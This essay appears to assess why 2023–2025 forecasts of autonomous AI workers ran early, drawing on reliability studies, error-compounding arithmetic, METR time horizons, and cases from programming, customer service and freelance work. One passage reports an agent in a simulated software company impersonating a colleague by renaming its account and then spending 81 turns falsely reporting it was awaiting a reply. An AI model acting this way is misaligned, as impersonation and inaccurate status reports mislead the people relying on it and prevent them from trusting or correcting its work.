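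Most of the other forecasters saw the gap between peak ability and sustained competence. Much of Aschenbrenner's argument is about how to turn a chatbot into a useful colleague. He may have underestimated how hard that would be, but he didn't overlook it. Altman described a junior engineer who would need a lot of supervision. In AI 2027, the remote worker arrives only after a breakthrough in memory. Amodei cautioned that programmers would still have work to do after AI took over writing code, at least for a while.

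Klarna and Salesforce had agents answering real customers every day, so they weren't relying on demonstrations. But in their announcements, they blurred the difference between a share of requests and a share of jobs.

### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of getting through a working day without a serious mistake. Someone who watched it for one day would probably be impressed, but if the days are independent, its chance of getting through twenty without a serious mistake is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Similarly, if an agent has an independent 90% chance of meeting each of a project's twenty requirements, someone who checked one would probably be impressed, but the agent has only about a 12% chance of meeting them all.

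The result changes a lot if the agent repairs its own mistakes. If it makes a serious mistake with probability e each day and repairs a share r of them before they do harm, its chance of working n days without a harmful mistake is (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ.

| Share of mistakes repaired | 20 days at 95% a day | 20 requirements at 90% each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 12% |
| Half | 60% | 36% |
| Four in five | 82% | 67% |
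| Nineteen in twenty | 95% | 90% |

How often an agent gets through a month without failing also depends on whether its failures are independent from day to day. Suppose twenty companies each give the agent a job, and it can do nineteen of the jobs perfectly and the twentieth not at all. It succeeds on 95% of days overall, and 95% of the companies get a month without failures. Real agents fall somewhere between this case and fully independent failures.

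By the same calculation, a person who has one bad day in twenty has only a 36% chance of a month without one. Plenty of people with that record keep their jobs, because few employers count a month as failed over one bad day. A bookkeeper who pays an invoice twice usually notices when the bank balance doesn't match, or hears about it from the supplier, and is then less likely to do it again. The calculation is a fair warning about unsupervised work where a single mistake ruins the result, but most jobs aren't like that.

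### Do agents' errors compound?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success. An agent's 99% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 99% of the time, would be about a seventieth of its 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of a 40-hour week would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 35 minutes. Horizons were then doubling every seven months, and Ord estimated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the recent figure in Faisal's (2026) *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the gap would be about 22 months.

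People did much better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. In METR's data, human success was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half and still above 20% at 12 hours. With a constant failure rate, the success rate would halve every hour and a half, falling to about 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours.) People may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, although Ord points out that averaging strong and weak performers would also make the decline look slower.

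In February 2026, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Hamilton's curves suggested that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, and that people's failure rate falls faster. A falling rate implies more failures on short tasks than a constant rate does. With Hamilton's typical value for agents, the agent with the 40-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about two minutes. METR's curve fits the data slightly better and, by Ord's estimate, gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

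Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that such curves can't reveal how the risk of failure changes during a task, because they mix tasks of different difficulty. Suppose an agent's chance of success halves with every hour of task length on one kind of task and with every ten hours on another. Averaged over equal numbers of both, it succeeds on 72% of one-hour tasks and 25% of ten-hour tasks. A constant failure rate that gave 72% at one hour would give only 4% at ten. The agent therefore seems less likely to fail as a task goes on, even though its failure rate is constant on each kind of task.

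Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a METR task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if runs were independent. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría, who measured the task length at which four runs in a row succeed half the time. It was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, at which a single run succeeds half the time. A constant failure rate within each task would make it four times shorter.

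Agents therefore tend to either consistently succeed or consistently fail at a particular task, and their failures look less random than they would if errors were independent. For five leading models in METR's older data, Zhao even found evidence that failure becomes more likely as a task goes on. But that reading assumes that long tasks differ from short ones only in length, and tasks that take people longer may instead be disproportionately harder for AI.

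Some of the apparent unreliability also comes from the choice of curve fitted to the agents' results. In METR's original study of time horizons, Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. METR (2026) later calculated that reasonable alternative curves could lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and double the 80% horizons. If both changes applied in full, a fivefold gap would shrink to about 1.6-fold.

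### Evidence on repair

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that agents are bad at repairing mistakes. The researchers had Claude trace the first serious error in each of 95 failed runs by systems of several cooperating agents. The median error came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something the agents had received or written contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the problem.

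One agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A person might occasionally make the first mistake but would be unlikely to wait that long without checking.

Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, however. If an agent made a mistake and repaired it, the run probably succeeded and was therefore excluded. The study shows how mistakes go unrepaired, but it can't provide the repair rate needed for the calculation above. The runs also come from collections that other researchers had already published, so they probably don't include the newest models.

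### Is reliability improving more slowly than accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning, and 26 tasks from τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail, and asked agents how confident they were in their results.

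They concluded that two years of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. Customer service improved moderately and the GAIA tasks barely at all. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The tracker ranks the agents by an overall score, the average of consistency, predictability and robustness:

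| | Least reliable agent | Most reliable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 16.7% | 74.6% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The comparison depends on how one reads these numbers. A rise from 0.69 to 0.87 looks small beside a fourfold rise in accuracy. But the shortfall from perfect reliability fell from 0.31 to 0.13, by a factor of 2.4, while the failure rate fell from 83% to 25%, by a factor of 3.3. Reliability still lags, though by much less. Robustness could hardly improve because it was already high. (These are the two ends of a ranking, so they don't measure change over time.)

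The consistency measure also hides some progress that an employer would care about. An agent scores as well for always failing a task as for always completing it, so the least reliable agent scores 0.80 for consistency of outcome, almost as high as the most reliable one, at 0.83. If an agent's chance of completing each task rose from 10% to 50%, its score would fall from 0.64 to 0.

More worryingly, agents are bad at judging which tasks they got right. The tracker measures how often an agent is more confident about a success than about a failure, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The most reliable agent scores 0.75, and another that completes 80% of its tasks scores only 0.54. A manager can't rely on such an agent to pick out the work that needs checking.

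Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say in *New Paper*, their summary of an earlier version of their paper, that they might be wrong because reliability would reach 100% in about three years if it kept rising in a straight line. They doubt it will, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They think high-stakes autonomous work needs accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stops being a concern.

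This research partly supports the charge. A forecaster who extended the trend in accuracy would have predicted too early a date for agents to work unsupervised. But the researchers repeated short tasks, so the results don't show how an agent would do in its third month on a job.

### Four kinds of work

Agents fared very differently in the kinds of work that companies and researchers tried them on, and a good explanation should account for that.

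| Work | What happened | Who catches mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing errands | Most users of ChatGPT agent left within months | The user, by watching or redoing the errand |
| Programming | Professionals came to use agents every day | Automatic tests, then an engineer |
| Customer service | AI took many simple requests and people kept the hard ones | Often only the customer |
| Freelance projects | Best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months | The client, on delivery |

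The charge that forecasters mistook peak ability for sustained competence explains little about errands or freelance work in 2025, where agents failed even at single, bounded tasks. It fits the simulated vending machines and Andon's shop much better, because agents there could do most of the individual steps but lost track of a delivery or forgot a rule.

Rabanser and colleagues offer a convincing reason for the success of coding agents. An engineer reviews the code before it takes effect, so an agent that fails unpredictably one time in ten can still be very useful. A customer-service agent's reply, however, goes straight to the customer, and checking an agent's restaurant booking takes about as long as making the booking. The explanation also fits how Klarna and Salesforce divided the work, with people taking the cases where a bad answer was most likely.

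### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks agents fall short as employees because they don't learn. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel described spending over a hundred hours building AI tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. Patel rated the models about five out of ten at these tasks and saw no improvement, while Patel's human editors kept noticing small things and got much better. Patel compared using a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving written notes to the next, a method that would teach no one to play, however good the notes.

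If AI progress had stopped then, Patel thought, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. The essay gives two dates at even odds:

- By 2028, AI can do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices, as well as a competent general manager could in a week.
- By 2032, AI can learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

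Patel also bet against two Anthropic researchers, who expected an agent to handle someone's taxes in this way by the end of 2026. With less than four weeks left, the best agents still leave about half of long office tasks unfinished, so Patel will probably win that bet.

In a reply on the same page, Daniel Kokotajlo of AI 2027 disputed the date, putting even odds on this kind of learning arriving by the end of 2028 because AI that writes code would speed up the research needed for it. In another reply, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that something else usually holds agents back. In software, he said, agents couldn't match a person given three hours, mostly because they got confused or worked poorly as agents. A new employee also learns little about a company in three hours, so a lack of this kind of learning wouldn't explain the gap.

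In a December 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel expected AI companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. He argued that the money companies spend on training models to use a browser or Excel would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job (the essay is reproduced in part in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*). The training might still make commercial sense, since a company can sell an agent that knows Excel today.

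The advances of 2026 mostly improved the notes that agents keep. Agents now get more out of these notes than one would expect from the saxophone comparison, but they don't always check them, as Luna's forgotten attendance policy shows.

Lack of learning explains why an agent that does well in a trial may still be a poor employee after six months. It can't explain the low scores on freelance projects, where the brief contained everything the agent needed. It also gives no reason to expect agents to do best at programming, since newcomers to a codebase are much slower than the people who maintain it. Programming may be an exception because much of what a newcomer has to learn is in the code, where an agent can read it.

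### Tests without the mess of real work

Brand and Burnham think the tests can mislead because they leave out the messy context of office work. They expected that even AI with very high scores would change people's jobs without replacing them, as people spent less time doing the work and more time delegating and checking it.

Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* argues that tests also judge outcomes too simply. A test marks code as right if it gives the correct output, but a company also has to deal with code that is bloated or duplicates something it already has. The essay describes everything models do as work from their "first hour on the job". Its author also doubts that agents can manage a long project by splitting it into small ones. A programmer who finishes one part understands the rest a little better, and that understanding is lost if a separate agent does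 each part and then forgets it.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's tests in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Yet when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

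Missing context is a good explanation for why agents scored high on GDPval but had so little visible effect on the economy. But the freelance projects were just as well specified as GDPval's tasks, and agents still did very badly on them, probably because so much of the work was visual.

### Slow firms

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who also worked on the reliability study, argue that AI will spread like earlier technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on their joint essay, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, building products that use it, early adoption of those products and the slower adaptation that follows. He emphasises a "big gap between models and products". An article from the publisher O'Reilly summarises their argument as saying that adoption sets the pace, and that economic, social and infrastructural factors limit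 how fast adoption can happen. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that a technology's effects on society depend on how people use it, so they are hard to predict from the technology alone.

Forecasts about agents' economic effects fit this argument best. Altman expected agents to change companies' output in 2025, but most firms that used AI that year still saw no change in productivity. Even a perfect bookkeeping agent would have had to wait for someone to approve its access to the company's bank account.

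Slow adoption by firms doesn't explain why people abandoned ChatGPT agent, though, since its users needed no approval and had already paid for it. Programmers, meanwhile, adopted new agents within months, and Klarna handed two-thirds of its customer service chats to AI in a month. The argument about slow firms also overlaps with the one about reliability, because a company that refuses to let an unreliable agent work alone is being sensible, and it may change its mind quickly once the agent improves. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan count reliability among the problems of turning a model into a product, which come before any problem with organisations' habits.

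### Early promises and late arrivals

Many of the forecasters stood to gain from optimism. OpenAI, Anthropic, Cognition and Salesforce sell agents, and Aschenbrenner's fund invests on the thesis of his essays. This helps explain the bold headlines and the job titles given to software, but not why some products disappointed and others didn't. OpenAI had as much reason to promote ChatGPT agent as Codex, but only ChatGPT agent lost most of its users. The AI 2027 team had no agent to sell and still expected faster progress in 2025 than occurred. Superforecasters, who had little to gain either way, underestimated progress.

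A more charitable view is that the forecasts correctly described what agents would do but were a year or two early. Agents that joined software teams on a small scale in 2025 were doing much of the coding at leading AI companies by late 2026. Devin came to match much of its description about two years after its launch. The freelance scores also support this view, since a forecaster who expected agents to do a large share of such projects in 2025 would have been about a year too early.

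Suleyman's one-year forecast is harder to call early. It fell due more than two years ago, and an agent still can't run a shop at a profit, let alone make $1 million. Calling a forecast early also describes the size of its error without explaining it, and people can say this of any missed forecast unless they limit how late it can come true. Two years seems a reasonable limit here, because Aschenbrenner and the AI 2027 team gave dates only two or three years ahead.

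### Length of task and kind of task

Some of the best evidence from 2026 suggests that an agent's success depends more on the kind of work than on how long the work takes. Agents can now work on software for days without supervision, and success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects got longer. The charge that forecasters mistook peak ability for sustained competence assumes instead that agents' weaknesses emerge over time.

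*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes early use of a model whose ability still varied greatly with the kind of work. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of Mollick's time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that tells equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments are planning. It read public agendas from 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues, and estimated its chance of success at 20–40%. Mollick thought the plan would have been impressive from a team of business students at the end of a semester, but stopped the experiment before the business opened, partly out of concern that customers would pay for a poor product.

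In another trial, the model rebuilt a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major factual errors in the result and estimated that people would have needed months to produce it. The first version was accurate but joyless, the second was childish, and some interpretations of poems ignored what Auden had written about them. The model corrected each problem within minutes of receiving feedback but identified none of them on its own.

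These are one person's impressions, but they fit METR's findings on judgement and Epoch AI's findings on its own work. The agent's weakness showed in the first draft, and more time wouldn't have helped because the agent didn't detect the problem. A forecaster who had seen only the agent's code would have overestimated its taste, but could have discovered the error in an afternoon.

The more common mistake between 2023 and 2025 was to generalise from one kind of task to another. Forecasters saw agents write code or answer exam questions and expected them soon to be nearly as good at shopping, design and running a business. Mistaking peak ability for sustained competence explains fewer of the wrong forecasts, mainly because agents so often failed from the start.

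A forecaster in December 2026 may be more likely to mistake peak ability for sustained competence than Suleyman was in 2023. As agents master more of the bounded tasks, the remaining gap between them and employees will consist increasingly of memory, self-correction and judgement, which a short trial tests poorly. Someone who sees an agent produce an impressive business plan in one session may infer that it could run the business, but the plan gives very little evidence either way.
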